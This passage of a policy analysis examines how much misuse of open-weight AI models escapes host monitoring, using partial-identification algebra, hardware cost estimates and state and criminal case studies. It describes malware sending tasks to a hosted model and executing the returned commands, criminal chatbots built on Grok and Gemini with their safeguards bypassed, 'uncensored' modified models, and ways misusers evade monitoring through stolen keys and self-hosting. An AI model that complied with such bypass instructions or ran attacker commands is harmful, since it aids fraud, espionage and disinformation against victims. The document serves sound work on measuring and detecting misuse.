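Download counts cover more people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face counted at most one download of each model per user per day, which removes many of the repeated downloads that make its public figures hard to interpret. The study's main results include only downloads from a model's first year, because some old software keeps fetching old models automatically.

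Among models created in the last year of the data, lmstudio-community accounted for 16.4% of downloads, the most of any account. It repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program similar to Ollama. DeepSeek's own account came second with 9.6%. The ten most downloaded models included 4-bit versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with half a billion. People have little reason to download files like these except to run them on their own devices. The download counts are therefore good evidence that local use is substantial, and they include people with properly secured computers, whom the scans miss.

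The study calls downloads a proxy for attention and reuse, not a measure of use. Even with the limit of one counted download a day, a server that fetches a fresh copy every morning counts 365 times a year. The most downloaded model in the same period was DeepSeek-R1, whose full version needs a rack of expensive chips. Many of those downloads may have come from hosting companies, researchers who wanted to inspect the files, or people who found they could not run it.

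Hugging Face download counts can't directly confirm the Ollama scans either. Ollama normally fetches models from its own library, so most people whose servers appear in the scans could have installed their models without adding to those counts.

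## From the visible share to total use: the arithmetic and the argument

Hosted traffic, exposed servers and downloads each account for part of the use of open-weight models, and no count covers all of it. Estimating how common misuse of a model is overall therefore requires combining what hosts have measured with a guess about the use they can't see. Simple algebra shows how much the estimate depends on that guess. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

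### The range that hosted data allow

Let h be the visible share of a model's use, p_v the fraction of visible use that is harmful, and p_u the fraction of unseen use that is harmful. Out of N requests, h·N are visible, and h·N·p_v of those are harmful. The other (1 − h)·N are unseen, and (1 − h)·N·p_u of those are harmful. Adding up the harmful requests and dividing by N gives the total rate:

p = h·p_v + (1 − h)·p_u

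If hosts see 30% of requests and 1% of those are harmful, the rate across all requests depends on the other 70%. The total rate is 1% if unseen requests are harmful at the same rate, but 3.8% if 5% of them are harmful.

Hosts can try to measure p_v, but they have no data on p_u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. So p can lie anywhere from h·p_v to h·p_v + (1 − h), which in the example is 0.3% to 70.3%. The top of that range is implausible, but we know this from how people generally use computers, not from the hosts' data. Even if hosts saw 80% of requests, the range would run from 0.8% to 20.8%.

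This is a standard result in partial identification, a branch of econometrics concerned with the range of answers the data allow when some observations are missing. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) derives it for any yes-or-no outcome. The range is always 1 − h wide, so collecting more of the same data doesn't narrow it. A host with a billion logged requests could measure p_v to several decimal places, but if it saw 30% of use, the range would still be 70 percentage points wide.

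Researchers can get a single number by assuming that p_u equals p_v. Anyone who quotes a hosted rate of abuse as the rate for the whole model makes this assumption. Hosted data cannot refute it, because the assumption concerns only requests missing from that data. The stronger a researcher's assumptions, the less credible the conclusion, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Manski adds in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* that better data can ease this trade-off. For misuse, that would mean data about unseen use, such as an anonymous survey of people who self-host. If a survey persuaded researchers that p_u is no more than 5%, the range in the example would shrink to between 0.3% and 3.8%.

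Weaker assumptions can help too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities knew the infection rate only among people who had taken a test, about 0.5% of the population in Illinois, so the data alone left a range more than 99 percentage points wide for the state's overall infection rate. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) added the assumption that untested people were no more likely to have the virus than tested people, which was reasonable because tests went mostly to people with symptoms or known contacts. Together with an assumption about how often tests missed an infection, this narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

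With AI misuse, people usually worry about the opposite, that unseen use is at least as harmful as visible use. That assumption raises the bottom of the range from h·p_v to p_v but leaves the top unchanged, so the range in the example becomes 1% to 70.3%. If unseen use were at most as harmful as visible use, perhaps because most people who self-host are summarising office documents, the range would be only 0.3% to 1%. Finding out which assumption is true would be far more useful than measuring p_v more precisely.

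Manski and Molinari could assume that a positive test was almost always correct, but hosts can't assume this about flags from an automated misuse classifier, which are less reliable when the harm is rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it produces about 1,100 flags, about 1,000 of them wrong. A host that reported its flags as its rate of abuse would overstate p_v about elevenfold, in addition to any error in estimating p_u.

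### How much harmful use is visible

Let k be p_u divided by p_v, so that k = 5 means unseen use is five times as likely to be harmful. Visible harmful use is then h·p_v out of a total of h·p_v + (1 − h)·k·p_v. The p_v cancels out, leaving:

visible fraction of harmful use = h / (h + (1 − h)·k)

| k | Visible fraction if h = 0.3 | Visible fraction if h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.2% | 95.2% |
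| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 16.7% |

If k were 5, abuse would be five times as common in the use a host can't see as in the use it can. A host that sees 30% of all use and finds 100 cases of abuse would then be seeing about one case in thirteen, and a host that sees 80% would still miss most cases.

There is no reason to expect k to be the same for all harms, because someone who writes malware has more to fear from a host's logs than someone who writes fake reviews does. The formula also fails when hosts have found no cases, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

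Most of the harm can be invisible even when k is low. For example, if 300 of 10,000 hosted users and 700 of 100,000 self-hosters are abusive, the abuse rates are 3% and 0.7%, so k is only about 0.23. But 70% of the abusive users are invisible because so many more people self-host.

### What a wave of bans does to the count

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, all through hosted services and with one account each. The hosts ban 600 of them. Of those, 420 (70%) carry on somewhere the hosts can't see, and the other 180 stop. Visible abuse falls by 60%, from 1,000 users to 400, but total abuse falls by only 18%, from 1,000 users to 820. In general, if hosts ban a fraction b of abusive users and a fraction m of those banned move elsewhere, total abuse falls by a fraction b·(1 − m), which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in this case.

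Since the hosts' logs can't show who moved, the number of accounts a company has banned is a useful measure of how much it enforces its rules, but not of how much harm it has prevented. The drop in total abuse from the same bans would also be smaller, at 9%, if another 1,000 abusive users had been self-hosting from the start.

Bans can also do more good than a count of users suggests. People who move may have to use a weaker model or slower hardware, and some will lose weeks to setup. If each of the 420 caused half as much harm as before, total harm would fall by 39%. But some people will open a new account with the same host, so even visible abuse will fall by less than 60%.

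Bans also change k, so an estimate made before a crackdown would be out of date straight after it. In the first example, all abuse was visible before the bans, but less than half was visible afterwards.

### Tokens, users and harm

The value of h depends on what one counts. Suppose 900 people use a model through hosts, generating a million tokens each per month, and 100 people self-host it, generating 20 million tokens each. Hosts see 90% of the users but only 31% of the tokens. If self-hosters account for six of the month's ten serious incidents, hosts see the other four, or 40%.

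These figures are useful for different purposes. A company deciding whether a warning on its website would reach most people needs the share of users, while the share of tokens matters more to someone planning data centres. A regulator who wants to know whether monitoring hosts would catch most of the damage needs the share of harm, which is the hardest to obtain.

The terms h, p_v and p_u must all use the same unit. Multiplying a share of tokens by a rate of abusive accounts gives a meaningless result. This mistake is easy to make because OpenRouter publishes token counts, AI Ping's researchers count requests and internet scans count servers. Counting people is also difficult because one person may use a hosted model at work and a local one at home.

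Unseen use is a bigger problem when researchers measure average harm per request instead of the fraction of requests that are harmful. The range for p had an upper limit only because a fraction can't exceed 1. Manski's general version of the result replaces 0 and 1 with the lowest and highest possible values of whatever the researcher is averaging. A single request could contribute to a $100 fraud or an attack that costs billions, and there is no obvious maximum. Without a maximum, hosted data put no upper limit on average harm.

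### Four premises behind the move to self-hosting

The formulas work for any k, but many people assume that k is well above 1 because the riskiest users will run models themselves. As an argument about any one person who wants to misuse a model, this needs four premises:

1. Hosts monitor their customers and act on what they find.
2. The person knows about the monitoring and cares about it.
3. The person can afford to self-host a model that is good enough for the task.
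4. No other way round the monitoring is easier, such as a lenient host, a stolen account or a stranger's exposed server.

If all four are true, self-hosting is the sensible choice. If hosts don't monitor, or the person doesn't care whether they do, they have no reason to leave. Someone who can't afford the hardware must stay, give up or use a smaller model. Someone with a stolen account avoids being identified by name, but the host still receives the text and could notice the abuse.

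Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) support part of this argument in *Beyond Release*, where they warn that malicious users can run and adapt a model on their own hardware without anyone monitoring them. But they also suggest that the cost of generating a lot of text, or high-quality text, could deter these users, which is a reason to doubt another part of the argument.

An argument with four premises can fail for many people even if each premise is usually true. If each premise held for 80% of would-be misusers, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41%. The premises are probably not independent, though. A skilled and well-funded group is more likely than a teenager to know what hosts log and to have the money for hardware, so the argument is most convincing when applied to the most capable people. But such a group could also steal accounts more easily, and then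 it might not need its own hardware.

Evidence about monitoring, motives and easier routes has to come from particular kinds of misuse, such as state-linked hacking and sexual content. Hardware prices provide a more direct test of whether people can afford to self-host.

### Running a small model

Running a model with up to about 30 billion parameters on your own hardware costs little. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculate that one RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card costing about $2,000, can run a compressed model of 24 to 32 billion parameters at 150 to 200 tokens a second. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) use the same price for the card. They tested four models of 8 to 27 billion parameters on it and on two cheaper cards, and put the cost of electricity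 at no more than four cents per million tokens. The $2,000 doesn't include the rest of the computer, but many people who play video games already own a machine that can run the smaller of these models.

Renting is even cheaper for occasional use. In early September 2026, the lowest price for an RTX 5090 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was about 14 cents an hour, or roughly $100 for a month of continuous use. Most listings were presumably more expensive.

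Buying a graphics card to save money makes sense only for heavy users. Knoop and Holtmann find that the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, but could take up to ten years at one million. Someone who wants to avoid monitoring doesn't need to recover the money, and only has to be willing to spend $2,000 on privacy. That price is a small obstacle for an organised fraud operation and a larger one for a teenager without a gaming PC.

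### Running a trillion-parameter model

Hardware gets much more expensive as models get larger, because all of a model's parameters normally have to fit in fast memory. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, because it is divided into many specialised parts, called experts, and picks a few at each step. This reduces computation, but as Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) explains, the unused experts still have to be in memory because the next step may need them.

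Pan et al. and Solaiman et al. priced the chips for larger models in 2025. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the hardware for Mistral's previous large model, and the table's price for that hardware uses Solaiman et al.'s figure of $32,000 per H200 chip.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Price of the chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | Pan and colleagues |
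| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 2 A100 | $30,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B, compressed | 405 billion | 8 H100 | $200,000 | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 8 H200 | $256,000 | NVIDIA for the chips |
| Kimi-K2 | 1 trillion | 16 A100 | $240,000 | Pan and colleagues |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appears cheaper than a smaller Mistral model because Pan and colleagues priced it on older chips. None of these prices includes servers, and Pan and colleagues also leave out staff. Buying hardware for a trillion-parameter model costs more than 100 times as much as buying a card for a small one. Most individuals could not afford that, but a government or a large criminal group could.

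Few people need to buy it, though. According to Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, the official compressed version of Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Estimates of what B200s cost to rent in 2026 vary widely:

- The lowest listing on GPUTable in early September was $3.06 an hour, or about $12 for four.
- *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) gives $5.50 to $5.80 for August, based on figures from the firm Silicon Data, or $22 to $23 for four.
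- EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November, or about $38 for four.

Some of the difference reflects rising prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rents had more than doubled since January. The rest probably comes from how each source measures prices. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53, well above what customers were paying.

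Even at the highest of these B200 prices, four hours with a trillion-parameter model would cost about $150. Running it continuously for a month would cost between $8,800 and $27,400. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that the examples in Mistral's own instructions all use eight chips, so a comfortable set-up might cost more. A person with a modest budget can therefore afford to self-host one of the largest open-weight models for an afternoon, but not permanently. The cloud company will still have the person's payment details, unless they used stolen ones.

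Compressing the model further lets it run on cheaper hardware. Spider's Web reports that Large 4 ran on a single Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory at about 15 tokens a second. The official version wouldn't fit in that much memory, so this must have been a smaller one. Versions of roughly 230 to 380 gigabytes exist, but Lautier points out that nobody has published measurements of how much quality they lose.

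AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes running Kimi K2.5, compressed to 375 gigabytes, on four linked desktop PCs. AMD sells the processors in those PCs and has an incentive to make the system look practical, but it reports a speed of only eight or nine tokens a second and a four-minute wait while the system processed a 16,000-token prompt before beginning to answer. That would be tolerable for someone writing a few carefully targeted scam emails, but very frustrating for someone who wanted a model to work through a large body of code, since each new batch of files could mean another wait of several minutes.

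### Paying more to avoid monitoring

Self-hosting a trillion-parameter model costs far more per token than using a host, unless the user can keep the machine busy. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. At the rents above, four B200s would have to produce roughly 1,600 to 5,000 output tokens per second to match that price, ignoring input charges. Hosts can approach such speeds by combining many customers' requests. A single user rarely has enough work to do this, and pays for the machine even when it is idle.

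*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds the same pattern with Mixtral, an older and smaller Mistral model. Below about 1.5 to 2 requests a second, self-hosting Mixtral cost more than using some closed models through their developers' APIs. That rate amounts to at least 130,000 requests a day, far more than most individuals would send. The comparison used list prices, so any API discounts would raise the threshold.

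Calculations that make self-hosting look cheap often compare it with expensive closed models. Pan and colleagues estimate that if a company used the hardware for Kimi-K2 at full capacity during working hours, it would pay for itself in 9 to 69 months, depending on which closed model it replaced. At Mistral's price for Large 4, which is about the same size as Kimi-K2, the same number of tokens would cost roughly $830 a month. Compared with that price, the hardware would take about 24 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

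So people who self-host the very largest models mostly have a reason other than price. They might need to protect patient records or trade secrets, comply with a law about where data may be stored, or hide a plan from a host. High prices keep out casual users of every kind, so the remaining self-hosters could be either more or less likely to cause harm than hosted users, and we can't tell which from the cost figures.

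The affordability premise also depends on how good a model needs to be. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 73.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while Kimi-K2 scored 76.6%. Kimi-K2 required 120 times as much spending on chips, yet EXAONE scored higher on a test of programming problems. These tests consist of short, self-contained questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a model performs tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as breaking into a company's network.

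Almost anyone with a decent computer can afford to self-host a small model for tasks it does well, such as writing persuasive messages or sexual stories. To self-host a model near the top of the open-weight range, which some long technical tasks need, a person has to rent expensive chips for short periods, accept a slow and possibly damaged copy, or spend hundreds of thousands of dollars. A hosted account costs a few dollars, so a lenient host would be especially tempting to people with these harder tasks. Mistral's licence may limit that option for Large 4, since anyone who offers the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, according to news.at. Mistral therefore has some say over who can legally host the model, though a host could ignore the licence.

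## LameHug and CopyCop: state-linked misuse on hosted and self-hosted models

Knowing who can afford the hardware to run a model privately isn't enough to tell who does so. Two operations linked to the Russian state made opposite choices about where to run their models. The LameHug malware sent its requests to an open-weight model on a hosted service, while CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, moved from a commercial model to its own server. Both operations had state backing and used models that can run on a single consumer graphics card once compressed, so cost doesn't explain why only one self-hosted.

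### LameHug's requests to Hugging Face

CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found LameHug after people reported suspicious emails on 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails went to government bodies from a hacked account and appeared to come from a ministry official. Opening the attachment started a program that gathered information about the computer and copied documents from it.

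CERT-UA published its alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), a week later. It linked the attack to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, but only with "moderate confidence", according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) from SSSCIP, the state agency that CERT-UA belongs to.

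LameHug contained written descriptions of its tasks, which it sent to a language model, and it ran the commands that came back, whereas most malware already contains the commands it will run. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the malware used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's API. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking tools, lists the same model and service.

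The model probably added little to the attack, because the attackers had fixed the descriptions in advance and could have written the commands themselves. They may have hoped that security software would overlook commands that weren't in the file, or may have been experimenting.

### What the companies could have seen

Hugging Face can answer an API request on its own machines or pass it to a partner that runs the model. Security Affairs and MITRE name only the API, so a second company may have done the computing, with Hugging Face acting as an aggregator. Each company's view would then have been different:

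- **Hugging Face** could see which account's access token the malware used and when each request arrived. The text passed through its service. Because the malware ran on infected computers, the network addresses that Hugging Face received probably belonged to the victims.
- **The host**, if it was a separate company, received the descriptions and produced the commands. It may have seen only Hugging Face as the sender.
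- **Alibaba** saw nothing, unless its own cloud ran the model. It could look up how often people had downloaded Qwen, but LameHug never downloaded it.

The account would not necessarily have led to the attackers, who could have stolen the token or signed up under a false name. The victims' addresses might have been more useful, because Hugging Face could have used them to help Ukraine work out which other offices had opened the attachment.

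A single LameHug request would have been hard to recognize as an attack from its text, because IT staff regularly ask models for commands that list a computer's hardware or copy a folder of documents. The same few descriptions arriving repeatedly from different government offices would have been more suspicious, but only a company that compared requests across addresses could have seen that pattern. The victims' security teams had a similar problem because, as Resilience Media notes, malicious traffic to a public AI service is hard to tell from legitimate use.

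None of these accounts credits Hugging Face or another host with the discovery. People noticed odd emails, and CERT-UA examined the attachment and found which service it contacted. A host may therefore not detect misuse of the models it runs. Once CERT-UA had published its alert, a host could have searched any text it had kept for the descriptions.

If CERT-UA is right about who was responsible, APT28 used a public inference service run by an American company. People expect a group like APT28 to self-host because it has skilled staff and state backing.

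The group may have chosen a hosted model because it made the malware harder to notice. An office computer that contacts Hugging Face looks fairly ordinary, while one that contacts an unknown server abroad may set off an alarm. Attackers have to avoid detection by both the host and the victim's security team, and the victim's team is usually the more immediate danger. This explanation is a guess, because nobody outside the group knows why it chose Hugging Face, but it shows that somebody who wants to avoid notice may have a good reason to choose a hosted service.

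### CopyCop's change of model

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) described a network of twelve websites that posed as American, British and French news outlets. The network copied articles from real news organisations and used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. It had published more than 19,000 of these articles by March 2024. Recorded Future, a security company, linked the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow.

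At that time, the network was "very likely" using OpenAI's models. Recorded Future inferred this from the articles the network published, not from OpenAI's logs. The operators had left instructions to the model and stock phrases from its output in the text, and one instruction, to take a conservative line against the French government, appeared in more than 90 articles.

By September 2025 the network had added at least 200 websites, and Recorded Future had come to a different view of its model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the operators were very likely running "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. Other people had modified these versions to refuse fewer requests. The company had four main pieces of evidence:

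1. Articles still contained leftover text from a model. In one, the model gave January 2023 as the date when its knowledge ended.
2. In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan showed a login page for Open WebUI, the chat page that often accompanies Ollama.
3. In an interview with French television, Dougan displayed a script that called Ollama.
4. Dougan said in a June 2025 interview that he didn't rely on commercial APIs. At a round table in Moscow that January, he had mentioned an uncensored Llama model and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

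The script is the best technical evidence, although it doesn't prove that any particular article came from that machine. The login page is weaker evidence, because people can also connect Open WebUI to commercial models. Leftover text can help identify the model but not where it ran, since a hosted copy of Llama would produce the same sentences. Dougan's statements are direct, but he is a propagandist and may have been boasting. Together, these clues make "very likely" a reasonable judgement.

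Recorded Future is less sure which model the network used, and its evidence on this is weaker. It calls the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another. The model it considers the closest match has a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, not January, though models often get such dates wrong. It suggests two modified versions largely because they are the most popular, so the network could easily have used a different one.

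Two other sources support the claim that the network had its own server. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024) draws on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service obtained and The Washington Post reviewed. According to the full article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, Dougan pressed for money to build a powerful server that would generate its own AI content, and the server was running by the summer of 2024. That was about a year before Recorded Future described the network's move to its own server.

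The U.S. Treasury gives a similar account in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. It says the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow institute that worked with Dougan, built a server for its AI tools with money from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which also helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed it. The Treasury doesn't give its sources, so it may have relied on the same documents as the Post. Dougan denied working for Russian intelligence and said the documents must be fabricated.

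### Blocked, dissatisfied or hiding?

CopyCop used a commercial model, was exposed by outsiders, and then moved to a server that no AI company could monitor. This looks like a clear case of displacement, though the sources give different reasons for the move.

The best-documented explanation is that Dougan had lost access to services he needed. According to the Sun Journal's reprint, some of the GRU payments came after his sites "began to have difficulty accessing Western artificial intelligence systems" in the spring of 2024. The article doesn't explain the difficulty. An AI company may have closed his accounts, or he may have had trouble paying from Russia. The Treasury comes closest to giving an official motive, saying that the institute built the server "to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block their activity". That phrase refers to companies that host websites, so it doesn't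 show that AI companies were monitoring prompts.

Dougan, by contrast, complained about bias. He told the round table in Moscow that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that Russia needed to train models from its own perspective. A user with this complaint wants different output, and downloading an open-weight model helps because they can train it on articles of their choice. They might want to do that even if no company kept logs.

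Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, is the source of the claim that Dougan wanted to avoid detection. Watts told the Post that Dougan knew he was less likely to be detected, or cut off from outside services, if he produced more in-house. Watts follows such operations closely and his explanation is plausible, but he inferred the motive from Dougan's technical experience. In the quoted parts of the documents, Dougan doesn't express concern that OpenAI might read his prompts.

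There is fairly good evidence that CopyCop moved because companies were blocking it, but only an inference that it moved to escape monitoring. The difference matters for hosts because they can still learn a lot by quietly watching an account for a while before closing it if bans are what cause people to leave, but may have no activity to watch if monitoring itself does.

### Did the move make CopyCop less effective?

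Someone who moves to a worse model may do less harm. Recorded Future thinks this happened to some extent, because modifying a model to refuse less can make it worse at following instructions. Leftover text in some articles showed that the model had failed to produce the format the operators asked for.

However, the network had made the same sort of mistake when it was probably using OpenAI's models, leaving the instruction in more than 90 articles. Careless publishing explains both sets of errors at least as well as a weaker model does. To show that the weaker model was responsible, Recorded Future would need to compare errors per article before and after the move, but it doesn't report those rates.

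Audience figures point the other way. A researcher at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, says in the Sun Journal's reprint that the network's reach grew dramatically after the new server started, from 37.7 million views in May 2024 to 64 million in October. But the 64 million is a running total since September 2023. If the May figure is one too, average monthly views rose by only around 12%, from about 4.7 million in the eight months to May to about 5.3 million in the five months after it.

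The language model may have contributed little even to that small increase. The network's most successful items were faked videos and recordings aimed at particular politicians. One video that researchers thought probably came from the network got nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. The thousands of rewritten articles mostly served to make the websites look like real news outlets, which an 8-billion-parameter model running in an apartment could do well enough.

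When reporters asked Meta in January 2026 about developers' responsibility for abuse of open models and how people might report it, the company declined to answer and pointed to its safety tools and responsible use guide, according to Carrier Management (2026).

Operators can easily get models with altered safety behaviour. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 collections of model files whose publishers had made such changes, and tested 20 of the models on harmful requests. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones complied far more often.

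### Criminal chatbots sold as private models

Criminals also sell chatbots that promise to answer anything. The best known is WormGPT, which first appeared on a hacking forum in 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks, reports that WormGPT's creator built it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and charged €60 to €100 a month. He closed it in August 2023, on the day a journalist published his name. The shutdown did not require action by an AI company or involve monitoring of prompts.

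Other sellers took over the name. Simonovich gained access to two later versions and prompted them until they output their instructions. One was xAI's closed model Grok, accessed through xAI's API with instructions meant to bypass its safeguards. All its customers' requests went to xAI, a large American company, although the customers thought they were paying for a special criminal model.

Simonovich concluded with high confidence that the other version used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. Its instructions mentioned Mixtral by name, and it gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. The instructions are good evidence because the seller wrote them, though what a model says about itself can be wrong. The instructions don't show where Mixtral was running. The seller could have used Mistral's API, another host or a rented machine, and only the last would count as self-hosting.

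The seller's advertising isn't reliable either. Xanthorox, another criminal service, calls itself a "bespoke, privacy-preserving self-hosted AI", according to Cloud Wars. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox in fact depended on commercial APIs, including Gemini, and that Xanthorox's makers had bypassed the safeguards. Claiming to self-host is good marketing because criminals will pay more for a service they think nobody monitors.

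Some services do seem able to run privately. Cato Networks (2025) investigated Nytheon AI, whose makers had collected several open-weight models and compressed them to run on ordinary hardware. CyberScoop describes most WormGPT-type products as combinations of open-source models and other tools. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) likewise finds that criminals increasingly use uncensored open models to power their services. But "open-source" refers to a model's licence, not where it runs, so these services can't be counted as self-hosted without more information.

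Stolen accounts are an even cheaper way to get access to AI. Rapid7 describes a market with three levels in 2026. At the bottom, criminals often default to free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services. In the middle, they pay for subscriptions. At the top, some services claim to host their own models to depend less on mainstream companies. The security company Sophos saw one seller offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. TechAfrica News (2026), summarising Google's research, reports that keys accidentally exposed by companies were supplying a black market in AI access.

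Using a stolen key is often an easier way to avoid monitoring than self-hosting. It takes no hardware or technical skill, and it gives access to a better model than most people can run at home. The host can trace the account only to the company that lost the key, and if the host closes the account, the criminal can buy another stolen key.

Resold access also makes hosting services' records harder to interpret. The Telegram channel for the Mixtral-based chatbot had about 7,500 members before Simonovich's study. If even a tenth of them were paying customers, 750 people could have been sharing one or two accounts, and a host that banned those accounts would record one or two cases of abuse.

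### State operations in 2026

A case from February 2026 involved both hosted and self-hosted models. OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

The status reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running locally. CyberScoop names DeepSeek as one of these models. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the reports also mentioned plans for an influence operation that would rely partly on Chinese open-weight models.

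Part of this looks like displacement, since a hosted model refused and the group apparently used something else. But the status reports also covered many earlier operations, so the group may have been using local models long before the refusal. A Chinese police force has good reasons to use Chinese models on its own machines regardless of OpenAI's rules.

The group was careless about being monitored. One member pasted descriptions of secret operations into a chatbot run by OpenAI, an American company, to improve the writing. A large organisation can self-host its main work and still leak it through one employee who prefers another tool. OpenAI could not see the local models and learned of them only because of that employee. Its information about them is also second-hand, and staff who write status reports may exaggerate what their unit can do.

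Another project came to light after hackers broke into Micord, a Russian technology company, in December 2025. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes documents showing that Micord was building a system for the FSB, Russia's security service. Officers would have used a chatbot to search media reports together with restricted files, including people's phone numbers and number plates. Micord planned to use Llama 2 but stopped work in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system.

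The FSB would presumably have run such a system on its own machines, because it could hardly send restricted files to a foreign host. It would have done so to protect its data, as a hospital would with patient records, so this wouldn't have been a case of displacement. Outsiders might never have heard of the system if nobody had hacked Micord.

At least one other Russian campaign was still using a commercial model two years after CopyCop set up its own server, even though the provider could read its prompts. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned a group of Russian ChatGPT users connected with the "Burke Institute", a website that published real academic papers under false authors' names. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were such papers.

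### Why the number of cases can't settle the question

The table shows where each model ran and what made the case public.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hosted, through Hugging Face | Reports of suspicious emails, then the malware itself |
| CopyCop, early 2024 | Probably OpenAI's | Hosted | Instructions left in articles |
| CopyCop, 2025 | Probably Llama 3 | Self-hosted | Leaked documents, leftover text and Dougan's statements |
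| WormGPT version 1 | Grok | Hosted | A researcher gained access |
| WormGPT version 2 | Mixtral | Unknown | A researcher gained access |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and others | Hosted | Google's research |
| Chinese police operations | DeepSeek and others | Self-hosted | Status reports edited in ChatGPT |
| FSB search system | Llama 2, planned | Never delivered | Hacked documents |

We can't safely conclude from the number of rows that misuse happens mostly on hosted models, or that it is evenly split between hosted and self-hosted ones, because cases become public in such different ways.

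AI companies search their own services for misuse and publish what they find. Anthropic (2026), for example, covers eight months of operations that tried to misuse its Claude models. Such a review can't find a group that uses only a local copy of Llama. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has a broader scope because it draws on Gemini, Google's own research, and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant's investigators may find traces of any model on a victim's computers, but only if somebody notices the attack and calls them in.

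Self-hosted use comes to light mostly by accident. The cases above became known through a hacked contractor, leaked intelligence documents, careless editing and a man showing his script on television. A careful operator who avoided all of these would not be in the table. The police could find a model on a seized server, but they would normally need some other reason to seize it.

Suppose there are 200 hosted operations and 500 self-hosted ones. If investigators find 20% of the hosted ones and 2% of the self-hosted ones, they will publish 40 hosted cases and 10 self-hosted cases. Readers will see four hosted cases for every self-hosted one, though self-hosting is really two and a half times as common. In general, if R_h and R_s are the numbers of reported cases, and d_h and d_s are the chances of finding a case of each kind, the true ratio is:

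self-hosted cases / hosted cases = (R_s / R_h) × (d_h / d_s)

Nobody knows d_h or d_s. Both change over time, so a rise in reported hosted cases could mean more abuse or a bigger team looking for it. They also vary by type of harm. Researchers can examine a propaganda site's output because the site has to publish it, but a security service that searches private files publishes nothing.

Misuse of open-weight models on hosted services can go undetected or unreported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report mainly on their own closed models, and in the table, no host of an open-weight model discovered the misuse of that model. If a smaller company had hosted Qwen for LameHug, it might not have had a team looking for state hackers or regularly published its findings. A shortage of published cases on such hosts could reflect a lack of reporting just as well as a lack of abuse.

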